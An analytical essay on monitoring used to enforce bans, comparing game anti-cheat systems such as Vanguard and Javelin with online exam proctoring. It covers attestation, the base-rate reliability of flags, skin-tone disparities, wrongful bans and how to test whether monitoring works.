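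Deciding what the server should expect is harder. Microsoft uses attestation for its own Azure servers, where it sets the policy for what may run. It cuts off and investigates any machine that fails. A game company doesn't know what every player's PC should contain. *Yes for DRM* (excors, 2025), a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, described Valorant's use of attestation, and another reader objected that nobody can calculate the right values in advance for an arbitrary PC. A system can instead record a PC's values at enrolment, but a determined cheater may have tampered with the PC by then.

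Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, uses Microsoft's servers to verify that a PC has TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot turned on. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) promised that cheaters couldn't bypass or fake this check. That promise seems to have been too confident. Techopedia reports that Activision later responded to claims of a bypass by saying Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability.

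A successful attestation shows that the PC started with approved software, but not what the person did next. A student could pass every check, open Chrome and ask a chatbot for the answers, because Windows and Chrome are both approved. On Linux, TPM-Attest also measures programs that start later, so it could show that someone opened a particular AI application, but not which websites they visited in a browser. Attestation is therefore useful for an AI ban mainly for protecting other monitoring software from tampering.

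Security hardware can also hide information from the player's PC. Alangari and Alharbi describe BlackMirror, a research system that kept opponents' positions in the game Quake II inside a protected area of the processor and released only what the player was entitled to see. Standard wallhacks then failed. This approach wouldn't work for an exam because the candidate has to see the question.

### Vanguard's 2026 option

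Riot's option to load Vanguard only during play covers Valorant as well as League of Legends. The option depends on a new Windows 11 record of every driver that loads. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on-demand mode that stops anti-cheat loading at boot* explains that the record uses the same chained hashes in the TPM as the start-up measurements. When the game opens, Vanguard can read the record to check whether a flawed driver loaded earlier, even if that driver is no longer loaded. Koskinas says the record contains only each driver's name and hash.

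A PC must pass six checks before Vanguard can stop loading at start-up. It needs Windows 11 version 25H2, which introduced the driver record, as well as Secure Boot and TPM 2.0. It also needs an IOMMU, hardware that controls which parts of memory a plug-in device can read. The IOMMU is a defence against cheaters who copy the game's memory to another computer, although some common devices don't fully support it. The last two checks are for the Windows features virtualization-based security and hypervisor-enforced code integrity. The first sets aside an area of memory that even the main operating system can't alter, and the second uses that area to verify code before it can run in the kernel.

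About 34% of Riot's weekly players already had PCs that met all six requirements when the option appeared, and Koskinas says the share was growing by one or two percentage points a month. About 3% had hardware that couldn't meet them. The remaining 63% or so could qualify by updating Windows or changing settings. They don't have to, since Vanguard still works the old way, but Riot may demand some of the same features from accounts it suspects of cheating or being bots.

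The change makes Vanguard less intrusive between games, but its driver still runs in the kernel during play. PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off when you're not playing* notes that the kernel anti-cheat in several other games, including Call of Duty, already ran only during play. EA's *Raising the Bar* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Javelin, the publisher's anti-cheat system. Riot had a sound reason for loading the driver earlier, but on PCs with these newer features it can now get much of the same information in a less demanding way.

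### Excluded systems and failed checks

When Riot brought Vanguard to League of Legends, people who played on Linux through the compatibility program Wine lost access, according to TechSpot's *League of Legends receives controversial Vanguard anti-cheat*. Gedela and Yaswanth designed TPM-Attest for such players, but they acknowledge a serious difficulty with modified kernels, which many Linux users run. If the server accepts only approved kernels, it excludes these users, and if it accepts any kernel, a cheater can use a modified one to falsify the log. A university with computer science students would face the same choice.

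Older PCs cause problems even on Windows. Riot Games' *Update from Riot on Vanguard* explains that the company didn't require Secure Boot for League of Legends because many of the game's players have older hardware. It also warns that turning on TPM 2.0 can switch some PCs to a newer start-up mode, which may prevent an older Windows installation from starting. Not requiring Secure Boot made the game more accessible but probably weakened its protection. Koskinas reports that cheats loading before Windows are more popular in League of Legends than in Valorant, which requires Secure Boot on Windows 11.

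Many players can comply once they have a reason to. During the public test of Battlefield 6, the share of players with Secure Boot turned on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%, according to EA. That rise may overstate how many changed their settings, because the share would also rise if people who couldn't turn it on stopped playing. EA separately reports that more than 4.8 million players turned on Secure Boot in the year to September 2026, after the company began requiring it in some games.

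A failed check doesn't prove that someone cheated. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) says some PCs fail because of faulty hardware or firmware, and certain versions of AMD's TPM software can cause an error until the owner updates the firmware. In each of two Call of Duty games, players who fail can still use one limited set of matches, with only others who failed. A player whose PC passes also gets a failure message if anyone else in the group has failed. In 2026 EA announced a stricter check for Battlefield 6 that would affect about 1.24% of active accounts. It said most of these players were evading its anti-cheat checks, but some were legitimate players who needed a firmware update.

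An exam board can't offer a less competitive version of the exam to someone whose laptop fails the check. It would need to check laptops days in advance and have a spare laptop or a seat in a test centre available. A laptop that passed once may also fail later. Microsoft warned that the Secure Boot certificates on most Windows devices would begin to expire in June 2026, which could prevent some devices from starting securely if their owners didn't update them in time.

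Monitoring programs can also conflict with one another. GameWatcher's *Valorant Riot Vanguard anti-cheat* reports that some people had to uninstall Vanguard before they could play Battlefield 6, which uses Javelin. Easy Anti-Cheat won't start a game while BattlEye's driver is running. In 2024 Dorner and Klausner reported that FACEIT told players to turn off Windows' memory integrity protection, a code-checking feature that Vanguard's new option requires. Under those rules, someone who used both services would have had to change the setting each time or leave Vanguard running from start-up. A student whose university and employer chose incompatible monitors could have a similar problem.

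Companies can reduce the disruption by turning on protections gradually. Respawn, the EA studio that makes Apex Legends, moved the game to Javelin in 2026 with some of the lower-level protections switched off. Kicevski (2026), in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement*, reports that Respawn enabled more of them as it became confident that they were stable. A problem with EA's own app still appeared soon after launch, and the company fixed it the next day. Windows takes a similar approach to untrusted drivers. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, Windows observes a PC for 100 hours of active use and at least three restarts before enforcing the policy, and starts over if the PC loads a driver that the policy would block. A university could similarly use new monitoring software in several practice exams before requiring it in one that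 counts.

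## Watching the person and deciding what a flag means

A laptop can pass every technical check while its user reads answers from a phone, so online proctoring also monitors the candidate and the room. This evidence is harder to interpret. Software can recognise a forbidden program by its name or code, but a camera only records behaviour, and somebody has to decide whether a long look to the left suggests cheating.

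### From the identity check to the recording

A proctored exam starts with an identity check. Typically the candidate holds a document up to the webcam, and software or a proctor compares the photograph with the candidate's face. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* reports that a law student, Areeb Khan, had trouble signing in to a practice bar exam in 2020. The exam program, Examplify, displayed a message attributing the problem to poor lighting. More light didn't help, even in his bathroom, the brightest room in his New York apartment. He began to suspect that the software didn't work properly on his dark skin.

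The identity check does little to enforce a ban on AI. It can stop a friend from taking the exam in the candidate's place, but a candidate who passes the check can still consult a chatbot. It also worries teachers. Balash, Korkes and colleagues (2023), in *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 125 teachers at George Washington University and found that teachers were concerned about proctoring companies collecting information that identifies students. Those who had used proctoring were often comfortable with the monitoring, but there were only 26 of them, so that finding is especially tentative.

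The candidate next does a room scan, turning the camera to show the desk and the rest of the room. This can reveal a phone on the desk or a second person, but it covers only one moment, so the candidate can take a phone out of a pocket afterwards. It also shows strangers the inside of someone's home, which has led to a court case in the United States.

During the exam, the software can record the camera, the microphone and the screen. Teachers often choose how much monitoring to turn on, so two students at the same university may be monitored differently. Some teachers have to use proctoring because their department requires it or because it comes with a standardised test they use, for example in nursing.

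A proctor may watch the candidate live during the exam, or someone may review a recording afterward. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) calls the second arrangement "record-and-review". It cites earlier research showing that a company may sell live and automated proctoring under the same label, so a university should check which one it is buying.

### What triggers a flag

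In record-and-review proctoring, software searches the session for anything unusual. Proctorio, the service in Woldeab and Brothen's study, flags "abnormal" head movements, wandering eyes, new tabs, copying, pasting and even scrolling, according to a Washington Post article that they quote. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examines Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 US universities use. Respondus Monitor flags a missing face, a different person in the picture and a lost internet connection. Opening a tab may well break the rules of a closed exam, but losing a connection is not a sign of misconduct.

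Honest candidates do many of these things. Yoder-Himes and colleagues watched recordings of 298 students, many of whom leaned their heads on their hands, wiped their faces or sat so close to the camera that their mouths were out of the picture. More than 10% had background noise. A window behind the candidate can leave the face too dark for the software to detect. Nervous people fidget, and many people look away from a screen to think.

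Some disabilities make flags more likely. A student with a visual impairment may need to sit unusually close to the screen, and one with a tic may move constantly. Software that looks for unusual movement could flag such a student in every exam. An approved accommodation helps only if the person reviewing the flag knows about it. The official who first handled the University of Canterbury case did not know about the student's accommodation.

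Flags can disrupt an exam even if nobody follows them up. Respondus Monitor lets instructors turn on alerts that interrupt students whenever the software can't detect their faces. Students also worry about wrongful accusations. Woldeab and Brothen surveyed 237 students who took exams through Proctorio in autumn 2020, and most said proctoring made exams more stressful. Worry about wrongful flags did not directly lower their results. But respondents had done better in the course than non-respondents, so the survey may have missed the students who suffered most.

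### Skin tone and flags

Yoder-Himes and colleagues tested whether Respondus Monitor treats students differently by skin tone. They collected the software's reports on about 357 students from one exam in each of four large science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. A researcher sorted the students into six skin-tone categories from photographs. A second researcher checked 40 of the photographs and chose the same category only 47% of the time, but was within one category 97.5% of the time. The team therefore merged the six categories into three.

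| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

The software also gives each session a priority score for instructor review. Students with darker skin were significantly more likely to get a medium or high score. Women with darker skin received flags about 5.6 times as often as women with lighter skin, though the study included only 24 of them.

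Different behaviour could explain the gap, so the researchers looked for it in the 298 recordings still available. They found signs of cheating in 12, none from Black students, but 12 cases are too few to compare groups. Movement and noise didn't differ significantly by skin tone, but lighting did, slightly. Students with darker and medium skin were more often lit from behind or from the side. The researchers doubt that this explains such a large gap, and even if it did, the lighting wouldn't be evidence of cheating.

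The study covers one program in one semester, and the company may have improved it since. However, *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) analysed four other proctoring programs, used in law exams, and also found that people with certain skin tones are flagged more readily. Proctoring companies advise students with darker skin to use extra lighting. This did not help Khan. It may help some students, but it makes them responsible for a fault in the product.

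### Live proctors and later review

A live proctor can clear up some flags immediately, for instance by asking a candidate to move a lamp or explain a voice in the background. This lets an honest candidate answer while the facts are fresh, but it takes up exam time. A proctor watching several people in small video windows will also miss things.

Later review costs less because the reviewer can watch only the flagged parts, but nobody looks at the sessions to which the software gives a low priority score. At Louisville, eight of the 12 students who seemed to be cheating had a low score, two had a medium one and two had a high one. An instructor who reviewed every session with a medium or high score would have opened 65 sessions and found four of the 12.

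Those numbers are rough because the researchers could no longer watch about a sixth of the students and would have missed anyone who kept a phone out of the camera's view. Measuring sensitivity properly requires volunteers who cheat on purpose, as in an experiment at the University of Twente. But the Louisville figures give little reason to trust a low score.

Flags may also influence the reviewer. Respondus Monitor puts high-priority sessions at the top of the instructor's page, and someone who opens a session because the software flagged it already has a reason to interpret an ambiguous glance as cheating. A university could reduce this problem by adding some randomly chosen unflagged sessions and hiding the scores until the reviewer has made a judgment. The random sessions would also give it a rough idea of how much visible cheating the software misses.

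### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 10,000 candidates take an exam, 5% of them cheat, and the software flags 60% of the cheaters and 5% of the honest candidates. It then flags 300 of the 500 cheaters and 475 of the 9,500 honest candidates, so only 39% of the 775 flagged candidates cheated. Although the software flags only 5% of honest candidates, most of its flags are wrong because honest candidates far outnumber cheaters.

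The general formula is

**share of flags that are right = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)**

The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 candidates when one or two of the figures change.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 300 | 475 | 39% |
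| 5% | 60% | 0.1% | 300 | about 10 | 97% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 1,800 | 350 | 84% |

Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% makes the flags far more reliable. A real system would probably need a stricter threshold to achieve this, and would therefore catch fewer cheaters. In the third row, sensitivity falls to 20%, but 91% of the flags are still right. An institution that wants to punish people on the basis of flags should therefore be willing to miss a lot of cheating.

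With a base rate of 30%, a flag from the original software, unchanged, is much more likely to be correct. Universities don't know their base rates, so a teacher who believes that everyone is using ChatGPT will trust a flag more than a teacher who believes that hardly anyone is, and neither can easily prove the other wrong.

The reliability of a flag can also differ between groups in the same exam. Suppose the software wrongly flags 15% of honest candidates with darker skin, while the share of candidates who cheat is still 5% and the software still flags 60% of them. Only about 17% of the flags in that group would be right. A reviewer who gave every flag the same weight would treat those candidates unfairly.

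An honest student with a 5% risk of a wrongful flag in each exam has a 40% chance of at least one over ten exams, if the risks are independent. They often won't be, because the same tic or badly placed lamp can cause a flag every time. A second flag for the same reason is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

### From a flag to a decision and an appeal

If only 39% of flags are right, a flag justifies watching the recording and perhaps asking the candidate for an explanation, but not a penalty. Even at 97%, automatic penalties would punish about 10 innocent people along with the 300 cheaters. Before punishing anyone, the university needs another kind of evidence, such as a log showing that a chatbot was open, or a candidate's inability to explain an answer in conversation. However, a frightened student may explain a correct answer badly.

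Louisville's official records suggest that the university was cautious. In the cases they reported, instructors never identified cheating mainly through the proctoring software, and they used its output as supporting evidence in only three. But instructors also told Yoder-Himes and colleagues that teachers often relied mainly on flags and rarely reported those cases to the college. A student who accepts a lower grade in a private settlement avoids a formal charge but gets no hearing, and the university has no record from which to count its mistakes.

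Appeals are difficult if students have to prove that the software was wrong, a complaint the Washington Post article also raised. A student who was looking at a wall, for example, can't easily prove it. A fairer procedure would require the university to show the student the flagged clip and explain what triggered the flag. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

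### Wrongful bans in games

Game companies punish people on a much larger scale. GamerHeadlines' *Apex Legends Javelin Anticheat Stops 265,550 Attempts* (2026) reports that Respawn banned 12,969 Apex Legends accounts in the first week after it moved the game to Javelin. That is more than twice the number of student malpractice cases that Ofqual counted in England's main school exams in summer 2025.

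There are too many bans for people to examine every case from the beginning. GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026) summarises a September 2026 interview with David Andrews, who heads game security for Call of Duty at Activision. According to the summary, automated systems issue the vast majority of bans, and Activision reviews those systems, so human review mostly covers the detection method rather than individual players. When staff investigate someone, they can examine the player's inputs, look for sudden changes in long-term results and reconstruct a complete match.

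A week before the interview appeared, Activision admitted that its anti-cheat had mistakenly banned FormaL, who plays for the esports team OpTic, during a public test of a new Call of Duty game. The company attributed the ban to "a unique overlap between separate detections" (Parreno, 2026, *RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*). Two detections aren't independent evidence of cheating if exceptional skill can trigger both. Exam software has the same weakness if it counts a nervous student's head and eye movements as two signs of cheating.

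A larger error followed in November, when an update to Apex Legends wrongly banned about 1,000 players, equal to about 8% of the bans in Javelin's first week. *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Respawn disabled the detection responsible and reversed all the resulting bans. Separately, the system for hardware bans, which exclude a computer as well as an account, had wrongly flagged certain devices. This made it harder to lift bans from players whose accounts cheaters had taken over. When an account has been taken over, the software may correctly detect cheating and still punish the wrong person.

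Respawn is also under pressure to act faster. 2game.info's *Apex LegendsのBANが新アンチチートで51%増 処分の遅れも認める* (2026) reports that some cheaters stayed in matches for up to four hours after Javelin had detected them. Respawn called this too long and introduced a system that can ban someone after a single match. Faster bans protect other players but give Respawn less time to notice a faulty detection.

Having a person check each case doesn't prevent every mistake either. The shooter Wardogs combines AI detection with human review. In September 2026 its developer, Bulkhead, permanently banned a streamer who had reported a cheater. According to *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪* (yasimas, 2026), the human moderator made the mix-up, not the AI. Bulkhead quickly reversed the ban, and its chief executive apologised.

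The number of reversed bans understates the number of wrongful ones. A company reverses a ban only if it discovers a fault or a player persuades it to look again. Respawn's faulty update affected about 1,000 people at once, which made the problem easy to notice. A detection that wrongly bans two people a week could go unnoticed for years. FormaL had a well-known team to complain on his behalf, and Parreno asks whether a player who doesn't stream would have got the same treatment. A few reversals may benefit guilty players, but there are probably fewer of them than innocent players who give up appealing.

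A Battlefield 6 player says they appealed a permanent ban and received only three dots as an explanation, according to *Battlefield 6 Player Sues EA for Allegedly Wrongfully Banning Their Account* (Co, 2026). The player sued EA in Brazil, and a judge partly granted the claims. Few people would go to court over a game, so most bans never get this kind of outside scrutiny.

Wrongful flags in proctoring are probably harder to discover than a faulty game update. They have unrelated causes, such as one student's lamp or another's tic, so the university may not see a sudden jump in flags. It would have to look for wrongful flags, for example by checking whether students with disabilities or darker skin get more flags that reviewers later dismiss.

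### A forbidden program and a glance away from the screen

One measure of a flag's strength is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, which is how many times more likely a cheater is to trigger it than an honest person. In the first row of the base-rate table this ratio is 60 ÷ 5, or 12, and in the second it is 600. A glance away from the screen must have a low ratio because honest people often glance away. A known aimbot running alongside the game should have a very high one because hardly any honest player would run it. Another engineer can also check the aimbot's code, but a recording of a glance doesn't show what the person was looking at.

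Evidence of AI use often falls between these extremes because chatbots have many legitimate uses. A student may have ChatGPT installed for permitted coursework, so its presence on a laptop proves little. A log showing that it was open during a closed exam is stronger evidence, though the student might have opened it by accident. A screen recording of an exam question being pasted into it is hard to explain innocently. But if the AI help came through a phone, the reviewer may have nothing except the glance.

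Universities have an advantage over game companies because they can show a student the recording. Game companies have a reason to keep their evidence secret. Andrews points out that every ban can help cheat developers work out how the company detected their software. A banned player may therefore face strong evidence without being able to examine it. Video clips of the play partly solve this problem, because they let other people judge it without revealing how the detection software works. Z0RN (2026) reports that *Call of Duty*'s official community account has answered banned players' claims of innocence with a clip, although the company chooses which clip to publish.

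Games can also respond to weak evidence with something milder than a ban. According to Techopedia, Call of Duty's separate matches for players who fail attestation give them a reason to fix their PCs without treating every failure as malicious. The game also uses limited matchmaking for suspicious activity, one of the topics Andrews discussed when answering players' questions in November (Kicevski, 2026, *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Lead Took Questions on Cheating and Ranked Play*). A university could similarly respond to an unexplained flag with a short oral exam or a supervised resit. This would keep an accusation off the student's record, but it would still take up an innocent student's time and cause worry. In the first example in the base-rate table, 475 honest candidates would have to take the extra exam.

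## Testing whether the monitoring works

The worked examples above assumed that software catches 60% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of honest candidates. Finding the real figures requires knowing who cheated, which nobody knows in an ordinary exam or match. There are four partial solutions. Researchers can ask volunteers to cheat and count how many the system catches, which measures sensitivity directly. They can compare scores from monitored and unmonitored exams, which shows whether monitoring changes results but not whom it catches. Game companies count bans and blocked cheats, which mostly measures how active their systems are. Researchers can also ask students whether monitoring deters them from cheating, though this relies on students answering honestly.

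### Volunteers who cheat on purpose

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty computer science students were paid to take a test that imitated one from their first year. The researchers asked six to cheat by methods of their own choosing, five to act nervously, for instance by muttering or looking around, and the other 19 to behave as they would in a real exam. The exam program filled the screen and allowed no other tabs or programs.

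Proctorio gives each session a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and by default treats 60 or more as high. It flagged none of the six students who had agreed to cheat and none of the 24 honest students, including the nervous ones. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per recording, without knowing which students had agreed to cheat. They caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student.

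The staff review depended partly on the software. Reviewers watched a whole recording only if Proctorio had scored it above 30, and spot-checked it if the score was 20 or lower. Full recordings bored them so much that they all switched to clicking on the moments Proctorio had marked. They also noticed that a laptop camera shows nothing below the chest, and that many room scans were blurred or missed the desk.

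Several cheaters used virtual machines, and others got help through a voice call. One student used paper notes, as well as a phone to search for answers and send a friend a picture. This case is the most relevant to AI, because sending the picture to a chatbot would have looked the same on camera. The researchers also looked for Proctorio settings that would put each cheater in the top 20% of suspicion scores. Even though they knew who had cheated, they found none that worked for three of the six, including the student with the phone.

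Six cheaters are too few for a precise estimate. If the software's true sensitivity is s, the chance that it misses all six is

**(1 − s)⁶**

If the software's true sensitivity were 46%, it would have about a 2.5% chance of missing all six cheaters. That is the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% confidence interval, so six misses out of six are compatible with a true sensitivity of anything up to about 46%. Bergmans and colleagues describe the sensitivity as "very close to zero", which is a stronger claim than the count alone can support. For the human reviewers, who caught one of the six, the interval runs from below 1% to 64%.

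The study also had too few honest students to show that wrongful flags are rare. None of the 24 was flagged, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing by the same standard that the rate was below 0.1% would have required about 3,700 honest participants and no wrongful flags.

This was arguably an unusually hard test for Proctorio. The cheaters had technical skills, knew who the others were and could plan together. The researchers had asked them to concentrate on technical methods, partly because cheat sheets had been virtually undetectable in an earlier informal trial. Nobody's grade was at stake, so the cheaters may have been calmer than they would be in a real exam. Proctorio also runs as a browser extension, and a program with more access to the computer might have noticed the virtual machines. These limitations apply much less to the phone, which any student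 can use.

A better objection is that none of the cheaters tried the crudest methods, such as openly working with a friend beside them. They avoided these because the camera would have exposed them. An experiment with planted cheaters can't measure how much cheating the monitoring has already prevented.

A test of the monitoring behind an AI ban would need volunteers to use AI in each of the main ways, because an average detection rate could hide a large difference between a browser extension and a phone. Wang and colleagues' experiment tested browser agents, but not in an exam under a proctor's camera. A university could run its own trial fairly cheaply. If 30 volunteers consulted a chatbot on a phone and the system missed them all, it would almost certainly detect less than 12% of such use.

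### Comparing scores

If students cheat in unmonitored exams, average scores should fall when monitoring begins. Many researchers looked for such a fall before ChatGPT existed. Their results are dated because they concern cheating with notes, search engines and friends, but they show how to interpret this kind of comparison.

Dendir and Maxwell (2020) studied two online courses, in microeconomics and geography, before and after their university adopted Respondus Monitor in 2018. Scores fell by 10 to 20%, according to Bergmans and colleagues' summary. Alessio and colleagues (2017) compared proctored and unproctored sections of an online medical terminology course. Students in the unproctored sections took about twice as long and scored higher. Bergmans and colleagues give the difference in scores as 14%, while *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, a study of Dutch economics exams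 that also reviews earlier research, reports it as 17 points.

Lower scores don't necessarily mean less cheating, because a camera can also make honest students nervous. Hylton and colleagues (2016) found a gap of only 3% and thought anxiety might explain it. For two semesters at the University of Minnesota, students who chose online proctoring scored 8% below those who took the exam on site. The difference disappeared in the third semester. This suggests students were getting used to the software, though different students may have chosen it each time.

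Fask, Englander and Wang (2014) separated the effect of cheating from the effect of taking a test online. Online students scored 14% lower than classroom students on a practice test but 10% higher on the real exam, which the online students took without a proctor. Taking a test online apparently put students at a disadvantage, and cheating more than made up for it. Comparing only the real exam scores would therefore have underestimated the cheating.

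Researchers can also check whether scores still match ability. A student with poor earlier grades who suddenly does very well may have had help, and if many students get help, earlier grades predict exam scores less accurately. Dendir and Maxwell found that students' characteristics explained more of the variation in scores once proctoring began, which supports the view that proctoring reduced cheating.

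The Dutch study used this method to compare online proctoring with a supervised hall. It covered 13 courses that switched to online proctoring during the pandemic, with 300 to 600 students in each. Students' earlier performance remained a highly significant predictor of their grades after the switch. An algorithm that economists had designed to catch teachers who tampered with school tests detected no increase in suspicious grade patterns. These results are good evidence against a collapse in exam security, but they can't rule out cheating by a minority, because earlier performance can remain a highly significant predictor across hundreds of students even if some of them cheat. The study acknowledges that both methods provide only indirect evidence.

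Vazquez and colleagues (2021) found a less favourable result for online proctoring. In a classroom course, students without a proctor scored 11 to 15% higher than those with one in the room. In an online course, the gap between unproctored students and those with a web-based proctor was 5% on one exam and 0.8% on another. The web-based proctor may have stopped less cheating, or there may have been less to stop, because online students have fewer classmates nearby to work with. The online class had only 83 students, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

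### The Brown University exam

A case from 2026 shows how large the gap can be now that students have chatbots. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, normally gives in-person exams in his course on welfare economics. After a shooting on campus in December 2025, he set a take-home midterm to reduce the pressure on students. The exam was closed-book but unsupervised. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) reports that 40 of the 86 students scored 100%.

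The midterm average was 96%, compared with 65 to 80% in earlier years, according to The Decoder. Serrano gave the questions to ChatGPT and got answers nearly identical to the students'. Many students had used the same convoluted proof as ChatGPT instead of a more obvious one. He then told the class that the final would be in person. Tom's Hardware reports that 18 students dropped the course and nine missed the final. Only two of the 59 who took it scored within 10% of their midterm result. The average on the final was 48%, the lowest for a final in the course's history, and 19 students failed, according to Fortune (2026).

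Fortune reports that 27 students dropped the course, apparently counting the nine who missed the final, and that 22 of the 27 had perfect midterm scores. By those figures, 22 of the 40 perfect scorers left, compared with five of the other 46 students. That difference looks suspicious, but the departures don't explain the fall in the average, because the published numbers imply that the 59 students who stayed had averaged about 94% or more on the take-home.

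The two exams differed in other ways. *No! You're saying students cheat?*, a blog post that quotes Serrano's interview with Inside Higher Ed, reports that the take-home was harder than his earlier exams but gave students unlimited time. The extra time could have raised scores even for students who didn't cheat. Distress after the shooting could have lowered scores in the exam room, and a final may cover more material than a midterm.

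Cheating on the midterm can't easily explain the whole drop. If students had only lost the ability to cheat, their average might have returned to the 65 to 80% that earlier classes scored on the midterm, but it was 17 points below that range. A plausible reason is that students who had relied on AI all semester had learned less. The Decoder refers to two large studies in which proctored exam scores fell sharply where students relied on AI for homework.

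The similar proofs and the size of the gap make widespread AI use on the midterm very likely. But no software monitored that exam, so the case doesn't show whether monitoring works. To test that, a university could randomly assign students to take the same exam in a hall, at home with monitoring, or at home without it. Monitoring would look effective if the monitored students scored about the same as those in the hall and well below the unmonitored group.

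### Bans, blocked cheats and infected matches

Game companies have far more data than universities, but much of what they publish is hard to interpret. *Apex Legends' Javelin Anticheat Stopped 265,550 Cheat Attempts in Its First Week* (Kicevski, 2026) counts the blocked attempts separately from the 12,969 bans that week. Javelin can stop a cheat from working without banning the player, and one player can presumably make many attempts.

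Two months later, Respawn said that Javelin was banning 51% more cheaters than the system it replaced. This could mean better detection or more cheating, because, leaving aside wrongful bans,

**bans = number of cheaters × sensitivity**

Suppose the old system caught 10% of 10,000 cheaters and so issued 1,000 bans. A new system that issues 1,510 bans might be catching 15.1% of the same 10,000 people, or still 10% of 15,100 cheaters.

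Other things can also raise the ban count. GameBusiness.jp (2026) reports that more players than Respawn expected kept using cheats that nobody had adapted to Javelin, which made the early bans easy. Some cheaters open a new account after every ban, so the total can include one person many times. Faster bans could even increase the total, since a cheater banned after one match can go through more accounts in an evening than one who keeps playing for four hours. The published figures also don't fit together well. Kicevski gives Respawn's figure of about 4,000 bans a day at launch, which would have reached the first week's total in little more than three days, though the 4,000 may have been a peak.

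Ban totals for Call of Duty need the same caution, and they leave out players in limited matchmaking.

EA prefers to measure the match infection rate, its term for the share of matches affected by at least one cheater. It sensibly reasons that a ban doesn't help the players whose match the cheater has already spoiled. For Battlefield 6, EA publishes this rate every month alongside the number of blocked attempts. *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) gives the most recent figures here.

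| Month | Attempts blocked | Infection rate at end of month | Later revised to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 580,389 | 3.09% | 2.28% | EA |
| January 2026 | 384,918 | 3.60% | – | EA |
| March 2026 | 333,832 | 2.97% | 2.39% | EA |
| April 2026 | 168,568 | 4.68% | 4.81% | EA |
| May 2026 | 218,695 | 5.09% | 5.52% | EA |
| June 2026 | 226,592 | 6.59% | – | EA |
| September 2026 | 439,945 | 3.41% | – | Kicevski |

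Javelin blocked the most attempts in December, when the infection rate was low, and far fewer in June, when the rate was highest. A high count of blocked attempts may therefore be good news, if it means that fewer cheats got through. But it also depends on how many people were playing, which the counts leave out. EA's tally of cheat programs reporting problems is even less useful. In December, 206 of the 224 programs and sellers it tracked had reported some failure, detection or downtime. In June, 107 of 112 had, a higher share, although more than twice as many matches had a cheater in them.

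EA attributed January's rising infection rate partly to better detection, because its staff had learned to recognise six more "stealth" cheats. In May it attributed an increase in blocked attempts to more activity by cheaters. Both explanations may be correct, but outsiders can't check them from the counts.

PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* raises the objection that EA can't count the cheaters it fails to find. EA answers that the cheating rate also includes suspects, whom it identifies from signals such as player reports and gameplay footage even when it lacks the evidence for a ban. This makes the rate more informative than a ban count, but it still misses cheaters who attract no suspicion and may include honest players who attract a lot.

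The infection rate for Apex Legends has a narrower definition. EA (2025) counted a ranked match as infected only if it included someone whom other players had reported at least three times and whom EA had banned for cheating within the previous 14 days. This measure leaves out cheaters who escape a ban, and better detection can raise it. *Respawn Says Apex Legends Hit Its Lowest Match Infection Rate Ever* (Aziz) reports a record low of 4.1% in the season that ended in May 2026, before the move to Javelin. That figure is not comparable with Battlefield 6's.

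The most informative episode in EA's monthly posts began on 12 May 2026, when the company turned on several new detection features at once. The infection rate for Battlefield 6 fell from 5.61% the day before to 3.14% within a week. Then cheat developers began to fake compliance with the game's security-chip requirement, which EA had relaxed for players with faulty motherboards, and the rate climbed again. In early August, EA predicted that fully enforcing the requirement would have "a good positive impact", and on 28 August it listed full enforcement among the changes for the new season. Throughout September the rate stayed between 3.27% and 3.64%, about half its level at the end of June. Because EA predicted the improvement, the drop is better evidence that enforcement worked than if EA had only explained it afterward, though EA also added other detection methods that season.

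A company can't tell whether more bans mean more cheating unless it knows its detection system's sensitivity, the share of cheaters the system catches. Its staff could estimate this by running known cheats on test accounts every month, without warning the people who operate the system, and recording how many accounts it catches. Dividing the number of correct bans by that share would give a rough number of cheaters. Staff can't test cheats that nobody at the company knows about, so experts should also review a random sample of matches, using the same standard each month. An outside auditor could do both and publish the results without revealing how the detection works.

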